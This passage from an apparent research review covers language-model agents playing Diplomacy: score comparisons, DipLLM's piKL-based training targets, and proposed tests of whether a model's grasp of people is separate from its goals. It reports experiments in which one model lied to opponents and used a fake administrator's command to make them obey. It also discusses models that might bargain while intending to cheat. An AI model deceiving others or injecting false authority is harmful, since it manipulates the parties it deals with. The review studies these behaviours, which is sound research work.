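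When players could talk, o3 scored only 0.65 points more than Kimi-K2, but without messages its lead grew to 3.1 points. The researchers suggest that o3's good relations with other players made it reluctant to take their territory. Judging by the reported p-values, however, the difference between the two leads could be due to chance. If the difference is real, o3 may have valued its allies, expected them to be useful later, or gained less from talking than Kimi-K2 did.

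These players are also easier to fool because they lack a separate planner. In another experiment, a model playing Turkey tried to win over six hostile neighbours, all played by Mistral-Small. Lies succeeded in 11% of attempts, and a fake administrator's command to obey Turkey succeeded in 31%. Cicero's imitation model was similarly easy to fool, but Cicero, unlike Mistral-Small, had a planner that could correct for this.

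### Strategy and human habits in one network

The DipLLM agent plays without messages, so it makes no promises. Its developers fine-tuned a language model to choose one unit's order at a time, based on the orders it had already given. In a mixed pool of agents, its average score was 23.0%, compared with 20.8% for Cicero and 5.7% for DORA. None of the agents could search ahead in this test, so Cicero played without its planner. DipLLM also won more than an equal share of games against six Cicero agents that did search. Its developers estimate that it needed 1.5% as much training data as Cicero, but they inferred Cicero's figure from the computing power Cicero used.

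The model learned from targets that the developers calculated with piKL. Their target for a complete set of orders $a$ was

$$\pi^*(a) \;\propto\; \tau(a)^{\beta}\, e^{Q(a)}$$

Here $\beta$ sets the weight on human habits. As in piKL, $\tau$ is the human anchor and $Q$ is the expected reward. The target for one unit's order comes from summing this quantity over all the orders that the remaining units might receive.

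Suppose β is 1 and people choose one set of orders 60% of the time and another 22%, but the second set's expected reward is higher by 1. Since 0.22 × e is about 0.60, the two sets get the same target. The network learns to give them equal probability, although the first set's probability comes mainly from human habit and the second's from its higher reward. Cicero's designers could separate the two influences by setting λ to zero, whereas DipLLM's developers would have to train the network again with a different β.

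More recent work treats this merging as an advantage. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train strategy into the language model itself, and contrasts this with systems in which the model is only an interface to a separate planner. The model still learns from human text first, as in the order Barnett describes, but afterwards there is no separate planner to inspect.

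Researchers can still test whether such a network's knowledge of people is separate from how it treats them. They could instruct a Diplomacy model to play loyally in some games and ruthlessly in others, and ask it in both to predict how England will react to a broken promise. If its predictions stayed the same while its conduct changed, the knowledge would not depend on the goal. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) cites earlier findings that prompts can turn a model from cooperative to adversarial negotiation without retraining, which suggests that knowledge and goals are at least partly separate. But this test covers only the goals people give a model, so it might miss a tendency from training that no instruction mentioned.

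Another approach is to look for changes during training. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists hypotheses that agents' diplomatic messages change as they learn, with agents increasingly offering specific concessions in exchange for commitments, building alliances against common enemies and analysing other players' motives. If these changes occur, they would show a model using its understanding of people strategically. They wouldn't show whether it had also come to care about keeping its word, because a player who intends to cheat has just as much reason to offer a bargain.
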